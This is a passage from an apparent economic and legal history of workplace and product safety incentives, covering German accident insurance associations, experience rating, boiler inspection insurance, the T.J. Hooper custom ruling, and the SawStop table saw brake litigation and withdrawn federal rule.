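The 1884 law let the associations tie contributions more closely to accidents by raising or lowering an individual firm's rate, but few did. The precision engineering association reported in 1909 that it had never done so. The north-western iron and steel association said in 1914 that discounts would bring "a host of applications" and leave members dissatisfied.

The other option was to create more classes, so that each firm shared its losses with fewer and more similar firms. In the 1880s associations had an average of 6.6 classes, partly because they lacked the records to draw finer distinctions. In 1897 the smelting and rolling mill association rated both gun drillers and smelters of metals other than iron at 35, so the two groups paid the same amount for the same wage bill, although the figures in its own statistics were 56 for the drillers and 25 for the smelters.

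The Imperial Insurance Office asked this association to use 26 classes in its 1900 tariff, then offered to accept 13. The association went from six to seven and said the office was interfering with its right to govern itself. In 1910 the association gave in and adopted 33. The iron and steel association in southern Germany eventually had 69.

Members also had a reason to resist accurate risk figures, since a lower charge for one class meant a higher charge for the others. In 1909 the south-western iron association proposed a risk figure of 23 for its few members who ran steamrollers, although their accident record justified about 15. They were too few to win the vote, and got a figure of 16 only by appealing to the office. Large firms had more votes than small ones, and Guinnane and Streb suspect that large firms used their votes to shift costs, but could not test this.

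### Safety rules and inspectors

An association could also order its members to take precautions. This solved the ten factory owners' problem, because a rule that made them all buy the guard would save each owner $10 a year. The associations wrote safety rules, hired inspectors to check compliance and fined firms that disobeyed.

Covers for belts and gears were among the most important requirements. In 1890 the Imperial Insurance Office told the associations that belts and gears caused almost a quarter of serious machine accidents. Gears had caught 731 workers, mostly where there was no cover, and belts had caught another 269. The office recommended covers and railings, and a rule that workers should replace a belt only when the machine was off or running slowly. Such advice also saved factory managers from having to find out which precautions had worked elsewhere.

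Many firms resisted, and the fines gave them little reason to comply. In 1913 the average association collected almost 6,000 marks in fines, or 51 marks for every million marks its members paid in wages. At the usual rate of 1.6 percent, insurance contributions on a million marks in wages would have been about 16,000 marks. Fines may have been low because most firms obeyed the rules, but Guinnane and Streb have no figures on how often inspectors found violations. Spending on rules and inspection nearly doubled as a share of contributions between 1900 and 1914, and most of it went to inspectors' salaries.

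### The German accident record

In 1914 the associations recorded 9.7 accidents per thousand workers, more than twice the rate at the start, and the rate had begun to fall only after 1907. The increase was in minor accidents. Serious non-fatal accidents fell by about half between the mid-1890s and 1914, and deaths declined slowly.

Guinnane and Streb distrust the figures for minor accidents because injuries such as bruises were not always reported. Deaths were hard to hide, and a worker could appeal if his employer played down a serious injury. Some of the increase in minor accidents may reflect better safety, because a precaution can turn a serious injury into a minor one. When an association's serious accidents fell by 10 percent, its minor ones tended to rise by about 4.5 percent. Growth in dangerous industries explains little of the national trend. When Guinnane and Streb recalculated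 the national rate with each association's share of the workforce fixed at its 1886 level, the rate hardly changed.

The study compared associations from 1885 to 1914 to find out whether risk classes and inspections reduced accidents. It allowed for lasting differences between associations and for changes that affected all associations in the same year. In the yearly data, associations had fewer deaths and serious accidents when they spent more on enforcement. The number of risk classes had no statistically reliable relationship with either deaths or serious accidents.

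These comparisons could mislead if associations added classes or inspectors because accidents were rising. In a second analysis, Guinnane and Streb averaged the data over the life of each tariff and used each association's size and outstanding claims in the previous period to predict its policies. The estimated effects were much larger for classes than for inspections.

| Change in policy | Deaths | Serious non-fatal accidents |
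|---|---|---|
| 10 percent more risk classes | 7.9 percent fewer | 12.2 percent fewer |
| 10 percent more spending on enforcement | 1.5 percent fewer | 1.8 percent fewer |

The estimates for enforcement are more reliable because past claims and size predicted enforcement spending well. They predicted the number of classes only weakly, and weak prediction can badly distort an estimate. Past claims may also be related to present accidents for reasons unrelated to the tariff.

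The estimate for classes is also hard to reconcile with the national record. Associations had nearly four times as many classes in 1914 as in 1885. If the estimate held over such a large change, the added classes alone would have cut deaths by about two-thirds. The trend was a fall of about one death per 10,000 workers over the whole period, so other changes would have had to raise deaths by almost as much as the added classes reduced them. Guinnane and Streb warn against applying the estimate to large changes.

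The published version of the study, *Incentives That (Could Have) Saved Lives* (Guinnane and Streb 2015), also concludes that more consistent use of rules and premiums would have prevented accidents sooner. It places more of the blame on the associations, which were at first unwilling to use their powers. The German evidence supports the conclusion about prevention better for inspections than for premiums.

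### Experience rating

Under the new workers' compensation laws in the United States, small companies' premiums also hardly depended on their own accidents. Aldrich concludes that the laws therefore had little effect on safety at these companies. Insurers dealt with this through experience rating, which sets a firm's premium partly by its own accident record.

The insurer starts with a standard rate for the industry and multiplies it by a factor for the firm. In a simplified version that leaves out the insurer's expenses, the premium is

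ZA + (1 − Z)X,

where A is the cost of the firm's own past claims, X is the cost the insurer would expect for a firm of that size and industry, and Z is a number between 0 and 1 that insurers call credibility. A firm that prevents $1 of claims lowers its later premiums by Z dollars. If Z is 0.1, the factory guard saves the owner $5, exactly as in a pool of ten. The owner will not buy it unless Z is above 0.8.

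Insurers give a small firm's own accident record little weight (a low Z) when setting its premium, because a few accidents, or none, reveal little about how dangerous the firm is. A workshop with ten workers may go years without an injury through luck. A low Z also protects the firm from a ruinous premium increase after one bad accident. Such an increase would defeat the purpose of buying insurance.

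Kniesner and Leeth's 1991 article *Improving Workplace Safety* gives an example from Georgia. A machine tool manufacturer with 25 workers that avoided an $890 disability claim would have saved $350 in premiums over three years. A manufacturer with 500 workers would have saved more than $1,500. The larger firm therefore had reason to spend more than $890 to prevent the claim, while the smaller firm had reason to spend less than half that amount.

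Insurers also discounted claims above $2,000, because they thought employers had little control over how long an injured worker stayed off work. As a result, preventing one injury that cost $20,000 would usually lower a firm's premium by less than preventing twenty that cost $1,000 each. This kind of experience rating gives employers the strongest incentive, per dollar of harm, to prevent minor injuries.

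Kniesner and Leeth, who wanted insurance incentives to replace federal safety inspections, review the evidence with that aim. Studies they cite found that when benefits rose, small firms with weak experience rating had the smallest reduction in deaths and the largest increase in injuries. This pattern is expected if experience rating encourages firms to prevent accidents. But small firms also differ from large ones in other ways. For example, they may be less able to afford a safety engineer, whatever their premium.

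More recently, California's workers' compensation rating bureau, WCIRB (2023), followed employers that had just become eligible for experience rating. Three years after their first rating, their claims had fallen 17 percent more than those of unrated employers of similar size in the same industry. Among employers whose rating had moved from a discount to a surcharge, the chance of having any claim had fallen 5 percent more by the third year than among other rated employers. The second result is weaker evidence, because a surcharge follows an unusually bad period and many of these firms would have improved anyway.

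Ontario greatly strengthened experience rating for all firms in 2004. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, which used data on 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007, linked the change to lower rates of several kinds of claim, including those for permanent impairments. Because the change applied to every firm at once, its effects are hard to separate from other trends in the province.

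### Fewer injuries or fewer claims

The California and Ontario studies both count claims, and an employer can reduce claims without making the work safer. If a claim would add $600 to a firm's later premiums, the firm saves $600 by preventing the injury. It saves the same amount by persuading the worker not to report the injury or by successfully disputing the claim. In the factory guard example, an owner who could avoid most claims for $10 a year by discouraging or disputing them would not spend $40 on a guard.

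According to *Experience ratings detrimental to workers and employers*, published by Canadian Occupational Safety, the researcher who recommended experience rating to Ontario in the 1980s recognised that employers might manage claims instead of improving safety. *Experience rating*, from the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research centre, reports that a study in British Columbia found that injured workers commonly did not claim. Some may not have known they could, or may have thought a small benefit was not worth the trouble, so under-claiming is not a measure of pressure from employers.

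Large American firms that insure themselves have the strongest incentive to prevent accidents, because they pay every claim in full. Kniesner and Leeth report that these firms' injured employees return to work in 10 percent less time than those of other firms. Self-insured firms also ask for more second medical opinions and more often dispute that an injury happened at work. This stops some false claims but probably also keeps money from some people who were really hurt. The fall in claims after an insurer introduces experience rating is therefore roughly an upper limit on the fall in injuries.

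### Boiler insurance and inspection

Insurers can also look for the danger themselves. A company that insures all ten factory owners would save $500 a year if each had a guard, and the ten guards would cost $400. Under pooling, the saving goes to the insurer instead of the individual owners, so the insurer has a reason to send an inspector.

Steam boilers were the main early example. As British manufacturers increasingly used high-pressure steam, boiler explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Many owners did not understand their boilers, and some attendants put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure.

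In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester steam users formed an association to inspect members' boilers, partly to remove any excuse for government inspection. It charged 30 shillings a boiler each year and offered no insurance. Its committee thought insurance would cause accidents, because it would "induce a carelessness" that deserved punishment. The association lost business because of this moral hazard argument. Its chief engineer left in 1859 to start an insurance company, which by 1865 covered more than 10,000 boilers, while the association had fewer than 2,000. In 1864 the association began to guarantee the boilers it inspected, which was in effect a form of insurance.

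The insurers avoided much of the carelessness that Fairbairn feared by spending most of the premium on inspection. Fressoz reports in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* that the new company charged 17 shillings a year for inspecting a boiler and 3 shillings for insuring it. British insurers inspected each boiler five times a year, once from the inside, and their engineers recorded corrosion and proposed repairs. French government engineers made one external inspection a year, mainly to check that the boiler had the safety devices the law required.

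In the 1860s about six in every 10,000 British boilers exploded each year, compared with about two in every 10,000 of those that insurers inspected. Part of the difference may be that careful owners were more likely to buy insurance. But that alone would not have lowered the national rate, which fell in the 1870s as insurance spread. By the 1880s insurers covered about half of Britain's boilers. Better boilers could also have contributed to the fall, and the national rates are approximate because nobody had counted all of Britain's boilers.

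Insurers inspected only when they had enough to lose. Bartrip found that some owners insured a boiler for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and that the insurer sometimes did not inspect it. The policies also left open who should pay when an explosion killed workers or neighbours. Much of the insurers' early success therefore came from owners wanting to protect their own property, with little help from liability law. Insurers wanted more liability because it would sell more policies, so they lobbied legislators to hold owners responsible for maintaining their boilers.

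The idea reached the United States in 1866, when the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened. According to Munich Re, its present owner, the founders meant the insurance mainly as an incentive to inspect and a guarantee that the inspection was good. Fifty years later, Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, put inspection costs at about half of premiums. He also reported that inspectors had found 178,992 defects in 1915, of which 22,077 were dangerous, including 453 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers without a pressure gauge. Fitch noted that owners were buying larger policies, partly because liability and compensation laws had increased what they might owe after an explosion.

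American boilers nevertheless exploded far more often than European ones. The rates below are Fressoz's yearly averages for 1882 to 1892, and the average deaths per explosion are calculated from them.

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
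| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |

Fressoz thinks that the Hartford company attracted too few customers to reduce the national risk as British insurers had done. Many American boilers were in sawmills scattered through forests, where the machinery was poor and hardly anyone supervised it. Fitch, too, found that sawmill boilers exploded unusually often, and he blamed this partly on bad maintenance. He added that small, isolated plants cost more to inspect because inspectors spent much of their time travelling between them. An insurer that charged for the full cost of the risk and the travel would have had to charge the highest premiums to the owners who took the least care of their boilers, and those owners did not have to buy insurance.

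## How liability treats new safety devices

A boiler inspector could object to a missing pressure gauge because owners already knew that a boiler should have one. When a safety device is new and few firms use it, a court applying a negligence rule has to decide whether a firm without it was careless. One way is to compare the firm with custom, meaning what most firms in the trade do. If custom sets the standard of care, a firm that follows it is not negligent.

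Custom is a convenient measure, since firms usually know more about their machines than judges and juries do, but it can keep a new device off the market. The factory guard costs $40 a year and prevents $75 of expected harm. If no factory has one, an owner without a guard meets the standard and owes nothing, so buying one would only cost him $40. Every other owner is in the same position, so none of them has a financial reason to buy a guard and the custom never changes. If courts applied the Hand test to the guard, each owner without one would face $100 a year in expected damages, and all of them would buy one.

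### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Hampton Roads in Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the harbour of refuge at Delaware Breakwater around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather. The next day they met an easterly gale off Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow leaked faster than its crew could pump. The tugs rescued both crews, and the two barges sank on 10 March.

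Four other tugs with similar tows had taken shelter at the breakwater on 8 March, and three of their captains testified that they had received radio weather reports that day. The government broadcast forecasts from Arlington, Virginia, twice a day, but neither the *Hooper* nor the *Montrose* had a working receiver. Each tug's set belonged to its captain. The *Hooper*'s was practically useless before the voyage began, and the *Montrose*'s was home-made. The captain of the *Montrose* said that he would certainly have sheltered at the breakwater if he had heard the forecast.

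The owners of the coal sued. No statute required these tugs to carry a radio receiver, but in *The T.J. Hooper* the trial judge, Coxe (1931), held that they were unseaworthy without one. He relied on custom, finding that almost all coastwise tugs carried radios. A captain testifying for the tugs had put the figure at 90 percent.

Learned Hand upheld the result on appeal for a different reason. His opinion, reproduced in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), counted only the radios that tug owners supplied. Just one company supplied them and the rest left the matter to their crews, so Hand saw no general custom. He then had to decide whether that excused the owner. A suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges had little power to manoeuvre in a storm. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually what the trade does, but wrote that a whole trade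 "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts had to decide what was required, and for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

The barges had also been unfit for the voyage. One was overloaded, and before departure the other had been leaking at least a foot of water a day. The court therefore held the tugs and barges jointly liable for the lost coal, and the tugs' owner had to pay half the loss of the barges.

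Hand's best-known words went further than the case required. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so he needed to decide only that those who carried them were right and "the others too slack". American courts have nevertheless adopted the broader principle, and generally treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. Medicine is the main exception, because courts usually let the profession set its own standard. But in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's supreme court held an eye doctor liable for not giving a patient under 40 a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people of that age. Several other state courts declined to follow it.

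The case is weaker evidence that trades lag in adopting new safety devices. If Coxe was right, most tugs already had radios, which their captains had bought. The barge owners also hired the tugs under contract, so they could have offered to pay more for a tug with a radio, as the bargaining argument predicts. But no one in the trade had a duty to keep the sets working until the ruling gave that duty to the tug owners.

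### From the employer to the machine's maker

Workers' compensation protects employers from lawsuits, but not the companies that make their machines. If the maker is liable, an injured worker can claim full damages from it, including for pain.

Nineteenth-century courts generally allowed only the buyer of a product to sue its maker for negligence, so a worker could not sue the maker of a machine the employer had bought. Courts began to abandon this rule after a 1916 New York case about a car with a defective wheel, and in the 1960s they made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. *Technology on Trial* describes lawyers rethinking accident law in light of workers' compensation, as mass-produced machines were exposing consumers to the kinds of danger found in factories.

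Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm done by defective products, so a claimant has to prove a defect even when liability is strict. A cracked wheel is defective because it differs from the maker's own design. If the design itself is the problem, the court has to compare it with something else. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of American law, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The court then weighs the cost and drawbacks of the alternative against the harm it would prevent, much as it does in a negligence case. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, calls this later stage a reversion to fault-based standards.

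This safer-alternative test makes liability depend on what engineers have invented. An injured saw user has no better design to cite until someone invents a way to stop the blade before it cuts off a finger. After that, a lawyer can challenge the design of any saw that lacks the invention.

### A brake for table saws

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, invented a brake for table saws. It sends a weak electrical signal through the blade. If a hand touches the blade, the body absorbs part of the signal. A sensor detects the change and releases a spring that jams a piece of aluminium into the teeth, which stops the blade within about five milliseconds and drops it below the table. The user typically gets a small cut. After the brake fires, the owner usually has to replace the blade and the brake cartridge. Metal or very wet wood can also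 set off the brake by mistake.

Salon's *Power tool industry too powerful to regulate?* (2013) reports government estimates of more than 67,000 blade injuries a year in the United States, including 4,000 amputations. In August 2002 Gerald Wheeler, who ran a wood shop in Arkansas, watched Gass and his partners demonstrate the brake at a trade fair by pushing a hot dog into a spinning blade. Saws had recently maimed two of his workers, which led to $95,000 in medical bills and doubled his workers' compensation rates. He tried to order two saws with the brake on the spot, but no manufacturer was making them.

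Gass had been offering licences to the large manufacturers since 2000. Talks with Ryobi went furthest. In January 2002 Ryobi sent a signed agreement for a royalty of 3 percent of the wholesale price, rising to as much as 8 percent if the industry widely adopted the brake. Gass returned it to have a small error corrected and never got it back. Ryobi's former general counsel later testified that Gass's company, SawStop, had asked for too much. Manufacturers also said that the brake would ruin the market for light saws, some of which cost only $100. Arnold (2004), in *Table Saw Technology Aims to Save Fingers*, reports that they also called the brake unproven in heavy use and argued that refitting assembly lines would cost tens of millions of dollars.

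Manufacturers also feared lawsuits. According to Salon, an internal Bosch memo from April 2002 warned that a competing technology could virtually eliminate amputations and so create "a new and significant liability concern". A former Ryobi executive testified that if one company improved its product in this way, the others could be at a disadvantage in court. Arnold's industry sources feared that fitting the brake to some models would expose a manufacturer to suits over the models without it.

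A hypothetical example shows how this fear could prevent adoption. Suppose a manufacturer has a million old saws in use, which seriously injure 1,000 people a year at a cost of $100,000 each. Juries think these accidents are unavoidable, so only 1 percent of victims win in court, and the company pays $1 million a year. If the company starts selling saws with brakes, their existence helps to prove that the accidents are avoidable, and 3 percent of victims win. The first 50,000 new saws replace old ones and prevent 50 injuries a year, but the remaining 950 now cost the company $2.85 million a year.

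If a rival sells the brake first, the success rate rises to 3 percent anyway. The company then pays $3 million without the brake and $2.85 million with it. So, leaving aside the cost of the brake, no manufacturer wants to be first, but each has a reason to follow once another sells it.

SawStop later alleged that the manufacturers had acted on this reasoning together. According to Midpage's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* (2015), SawStop claimed they agreed at a meeting in October 2001 that either all of them would adopt the technology or none would. The manufacturers denied a boycott, and JLC's *SawStop v. The World* quotes their argument that several of them had offered to license the brake months after the meeting. No court decided whether the agreement existed. A federal appeals court allowed the boycott claim to proceed in 2015, but Justia's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018)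 records that SawStop finally lost because it had sued too late.

Five companies, including Ryobi, Bosch and Black & Decker, openly formed a joint venture to develop their own system. The venture ended in 2009 with a design that pulled the blade below the table without damaging the blade, but by 2013 none of the companies had put it in a saw. They blamed SawStop's patents. SawStop had meanwhile started making saws itself and had sold about 40,000 since 2004.

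### Osorio v. One World Technologies

Carlos Osorio was installing a hardwood floor near Boston on 19 April 2005 when his left hand slid into the blade of a Ryobi saw. His employer had bought the saw for $179. It had no brake, and Osorio was not using the blade guard. His medical bills came to more than $384,000.

Osorio sued Ryobi, and Gass testified for him that the brake would have added less than $150 to the price. In 2010 a jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million. It also found him 35 percent at fault, but this did not reduce the award, because the jury had found Ryobi liable for breach of warranty as well as negligence. In Massachusetts this kind of warranty claim works much like strict product liability.

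Ryobi appealed, arguing that Osorio had not shown a workable alternative for a light, inexpensive saw, since adding a brake would make it larger, heavier and more expensive. It compared the case to an earlier one in which a court had refused to require a Volkswagen minibus to withstand a crash as well as an ordinary car. Ryobi argued that Osorio was likewise attacking a whole type of product rather than a flaw in one design.

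The appeals court rejected the argument. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.*, Torruella (2011) explained that a Massachusetts jury weighs the gravity and likelihood of the danger against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. The claimant does not have to win on every factor. The jury had heard hours of evidence about whether a small saw could carry the brake and absorb the force of a sudden stop, and it was entitled to find that one could. An industry group argued that the best proof of a design's feasibility was its presence on the market. Torruella rejected this too, noting that Massachusetts law lets a lawyer argue that an industry's standards should be stricter. The decision applies Hand's view of custom to product design.

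A columnist in the Sun Journal thought that Osorio's employer deserved most of the blame and that Osorio's lawyer had pursued Ryobi because it had more money. The employer did choose the saw, but a small contractor's insurance premium gave it little reason to choose a safer one. If manufacturers have to pay for injuries from saws without brakes, the price of those saws rises, which gives the contractor more reason to buy one with a brake.

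Government estimates put the total cost of table saw injuries at $2.36 billion a year, and the industry counted about 9.5 million saws in use, which comes to roughly $250 a year for each saw. Staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for such products, estimated that the technology could prevent or reduce 70 to 90 percent of blade injuries. If a $150 brake eliminated the cost of 70 percent of injuries, it would save about $175 per saw each year and pay for itself in less than a year. The industry called the injury estimates inflated, and the average is a poor guide to the savings on a saw that someone uses twice a year, but the estimated savings over several years would still far exceed the brake's price.

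The lawsuits cost manufacturers much less than that. By 2013 injured users had brought about 150 suits, and about 70 had settled. Of three that had gone to trial, Osorio won his, Ryobi won one in Chicago, and one in Los Angeles ended without a verdict and then settled. If all 150 claimants had received as much as Osorio, the total would have been $225 million. Americans bought about 500,000 table saws a year, and fitting them with brakes at $150 each would have cost $75 million a year, so $225 million would have covered three years of brakes. The suits probably cost far less than $225 million, so they gave manufacturers only a weak reason to change their saws.

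### Improvements after an accident

After Angelo Guira's death, the pipe works put up an iron plate. A jury might take this as an admission that the plate should have been there before. If juries could hear about such changes, a firm's lawyer might advise leaving the danger in place until the case was over.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a claimant from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The aim is to let firms improve safety without harming their defence. A claimant can still use the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the firm denies it.

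The rule gave saw manufacturers little protection from what they feared, because it covers only measures taken after the injury in dispute. If a company had put brakes on all its new saws in 2005 and one of its older saws had cut off a finger in 2010, the rule would not have kept the change out of evidence. With millions of old saws in use, most future claims would have been like this. Courts also generally apply the rule only to the defendant's own improvements, so a claimant can still cite a competitor's brake.

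Not all state courts extend the rule to product liability. California's supreme court refused to do so in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974). It thought that a mass producer would improve a dangerous product anyway, because leaving it unchanged would bring many more injuries and lawsuits. The table saw record casts some doubt on this. Manufacturers' own documents show that they worried about the brake's effect on liability, although the royalties, the engineering and the price of the saws were also reasons not to adopt it.

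### The proposed federal rule

In 2003 SawStop and its supporters asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to require the technology. The Commission did not begin formal rulemaking until 2011. In 2017 it proposed that a table saw should cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe moving towards the blade at one metre per second. Manufacturers could use any device that met this limit.

Adler (2017), in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard*, cites a staff estimate that the standard would produce net benefits of $625 million to $2.3 billion a year. He notes that industry members had repeatedly voted against adding the technology to their voluntary standard. He also argues that a reasonable risk can become unreasonable once a safer design reaches the market, which is the reasoning behind the safer-alternative test.

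Patents were the main obstacle to agreement. When Bosch released a saw that dropped its blade without a brake, SawStop brought a case at the U.S. International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. A judge there recommended a ban in September 2016, according to USITC records. In 2024 SawStop promised to give up a broad patent that runs until 2033, but only when a federal rule took effect. In May of that year it sued another competitor, Felder. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024), by two members of the safety commission, said the suit showed that SawStop meant to use its patents as a "gatekeeper". The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, argues in *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that other SawStop patents could also block competing designs.

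The safety commission announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the proposal. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* objected to regulations that raise costs, restrict consumers' choice or reduce competition without reasonably advancing safety. The withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025, and any future rule would need a new proposal (Federal Register, 2025). In 2026 American manufacturers could still sell table saws without the technology.

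Stricter liability also makes patents on safety devices more valuable. If a lawsuit would cost a manufacturer $20 for each saw it sells, the manufacturer will pay up to $20 per saw for a licence to avoid the suit, on top of whatever its customers will pay for the brake. The higher value encourages people to invent safety devices, but it also lets the patent owner ask for more. If the owner and the manufacturers cannot agree on a price, most saws are sold without the device.

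### Studies of liability and innovation

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending and new products. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs were associated with more innovation. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by an estimated 15 percent. At very high levels, the effect was negative. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were responding to claims about defective designs. But industries with costly lawsuits differ from others in many ways, and the study could not control for all of those differences.

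*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) examines how medical device patenting changed after some states limited the damages that patients could win from doctors and hospitals. Inventors filed about 14 percent fewer patents for these devices, and the effect was strongest in the fields where patients sued most often. The laws protected the users of devices, not their makers. A doctor with less to fear from a lawsuit has less reason to pay for a safer instrument, just as Wheeler would have had less reason to order two saws if his premium had not doubled.

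A later study by Galasso and Luo, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found the opposite effect. Around 1990, after the jaw implant maker Vitek had gone bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed began suing DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in them. Suits over silicone breast implants then added to suppliers' fears. DuPont and other large companies restricted sales of their materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the change, and found that implant patenting fell by about 36 percent relative to patenting of the other devices. The suppliers' own patenting of new polymers did not fall significantly.

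DuPont had earned only a few cents from the Teflon in each jaw implant. If a supplier makes 5 cents on each implant and one patient in 10,000 sues, it earns $500 for every lawsuit. Defending one costs far more than that, so the supplier loses money even if it wins every case. It also cannot make the implant safer, because another company designs it. It could raise its price to cover the lawsuits, but it would have to predict them years ahead, and implants are such a small part of its business that leaving the market is easier. In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of implant materials from most such suits unless they failed to meet the agreed specifications.

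*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), also by Galasso and Luo, examines what happened after news broke in late 2009 that CT scanners had given patients excessive doses of radiation. Patents and product approvals for radiation devices rose relative to those for other medical devices, especially for technology that reduced the dose. The study measures the effect of greater public concern about radiation, so it cannot isolate the effect of the threat of lawsuits. Unlike the polymer suppliers, scanner makers could redesign their own machines and had customers willing to pay for safer ones.

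## Safety mandates and inspection

A safety mandate is a legal rule that requires a particular device or practice. The table saw rule that the safety commission dropped in 2025 would have been one. A legislature or agency, rather than the firm, chooses the precaution, and a firm that lacks it can be fined even if it has not injured anyone.

### Comparing liability with regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compared the two systems on four points: whether firms or the government know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for all the harm it might cause, whether its victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

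Liability is well suited to unguarded gears on most of these points. The factory owner knows how often people reach past the gear and what a cover would cost. A worker who loses a finger knows at once which machine caused the injury, and most employers can afford to compensate the worker. Courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must also visit factories where nobody will ever get hurt. The old employers' liability law still handled such injuries badly because so many workers could not win a case or afford to bring one. An inspector, on the other hand, can see in a few seconds whether a gear has a cover.

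Liability works less well for diseases that develop slowly. A worker may not know for years that he is ill, and by then he may be unable to show which employer's dust or fumes caused his illness, or the employer may have closed. A government laboratory may also know more than the employer about what dose is dangerous.

*Workplace Safety Policy* (Kniesner and Leeth 2000) describes a case at the Pymm Thermometer Corporation in Brooklyn. In 1981 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which Congress created in 1970 to inspect workplaces, found mercury fumes there at five times the normal level. OSHA fined Pymm $1,400 and gave the company six months to remove the hazard. Five years later Pymm still had not installed the ventilation it needed. The inspectors had also missed a windowless cellar room where people recovered mercury from broken thermometers.

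In 1985 a Pymm worker named Vidal Rodriguez broke his elbow, and the doctors who treated him found he had mercury poisoning. The city's health department then tested 64 workers and found hazardous mercury levels in about a third of them. When OSHA returned, Rodriguez told the inspectors about the cellar, and they searched for more than a day before finding it. OSHA fined the company $30,100. According to Kniesner and Leeth, a criminal prosecution, lawsuits by other workers and an eviction together closed the factory a few years later.

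The workers could hardly have sued over a poisoning that nobody had diagnosed, which is Shavell's reason for regulating such hazards. But the regulator also failed, first because it did not know about the cellar and then because its fines were too small to change anything. Once the workers knew they had been poisoned, their lawsuits helped bring about the changes that inspections had not.

Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulation is imperfect because the regulator does not know how dangerous each firm is, and liability is too weak if some victims do not sue or some firms cannot pay.

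The factory guard illustrates both problems. The $40 guard prevents $75 of harm a year at a typical factory, but if only half of the victims sue, it saves a strictly liable owner just $37.50 in damages, so he does not buy it. A mandate makes him buy it, and society gains $35. But the mandate also applies to an owner whose machine runs so rarely that the guard prevents only $20 of harm, and there it wastes $20. A third owner runs his machine day and night, and adding a $50 interlock would prevent a further $120 of harm. A regulator who cannot tell the factories apart would not require interlocks everywhere, but the third owner will buy one without a mandate if half of his victims sue, because it saves him $60 in damages.

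### Early mandates in mines and factories

Some early mandates drew on better knowledge than individual firms had. The first miners' safety lamps, from before 1820, kept the flame away from explosive gas, but their inventors designed them for still air. When mines installed mechanical ventilators, the moving air blew the lamps out. Miners then had to walk up to three miles to relight them or risk an explosion by relighting them nearby. The Belgian engineer Mathieu-Louis Mueseler designed a lamp that could withstand a slight breeze. Belgium required its mines to use it from 1851, after a government commission investigated. In 1876, France required a version of it in gassy mines.

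Murray and Silvestre cite a historian who attributes much of the fall in Belgian mining deaths to this lamp. They argue that such inventions improved safety as much as regulation did, though in this case regulation helped the invention spread. Experts could also mislead the industry. After an explosion in 1875 at a mine thought to be free of gas, two eminent French scientists wrongly concluded that coal dust could not explode by itself. French researchers accepted this conclusion for decades, until a disaster at Courrières killed 1,099 miners in 1906.

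The first US rule on the physical safety of workplaces was a Massachusetts law of 1877, which Chelius quotes. It required manufacturers to guard, "as far as practicable", any belts, shafts, gears and drums that an inspector considered dangerous. The law covered fewer than 350,000 employees. Because inspectors decided which machines needed guards, the state did not have to write a rule for every machine, but an owner could wait for an inspector to arrive before adding guards. Fishback (2006), in *The Irony of Reform*, dates the state's first provision for factory inspectors to 1879. Other states followed over the next few decades, though West Virginia and Tennessee authorized inspections but did not appoint regular inspectors.

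Coal mining laws came slightly earlier. Pennsylvania passed one for its anthracite mines in 1869, and the main states producing softer, bituminous coal followed between 1872 and 1912. Virginia was the last, in 1912, four years before Jim Hurd died there. The early laws dealt mainly with mine maps, ventilation and explosions. Fishback lists thirteen stricter provisions that states could add, such as insulating electric wires, providing enough timber for the roof and letting inspectors close a dangerous mine. In 1902 no state had more than eight. By 1930 the number ranged from three in Texas to ten in Pennsylvania.

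### Too few inspectors

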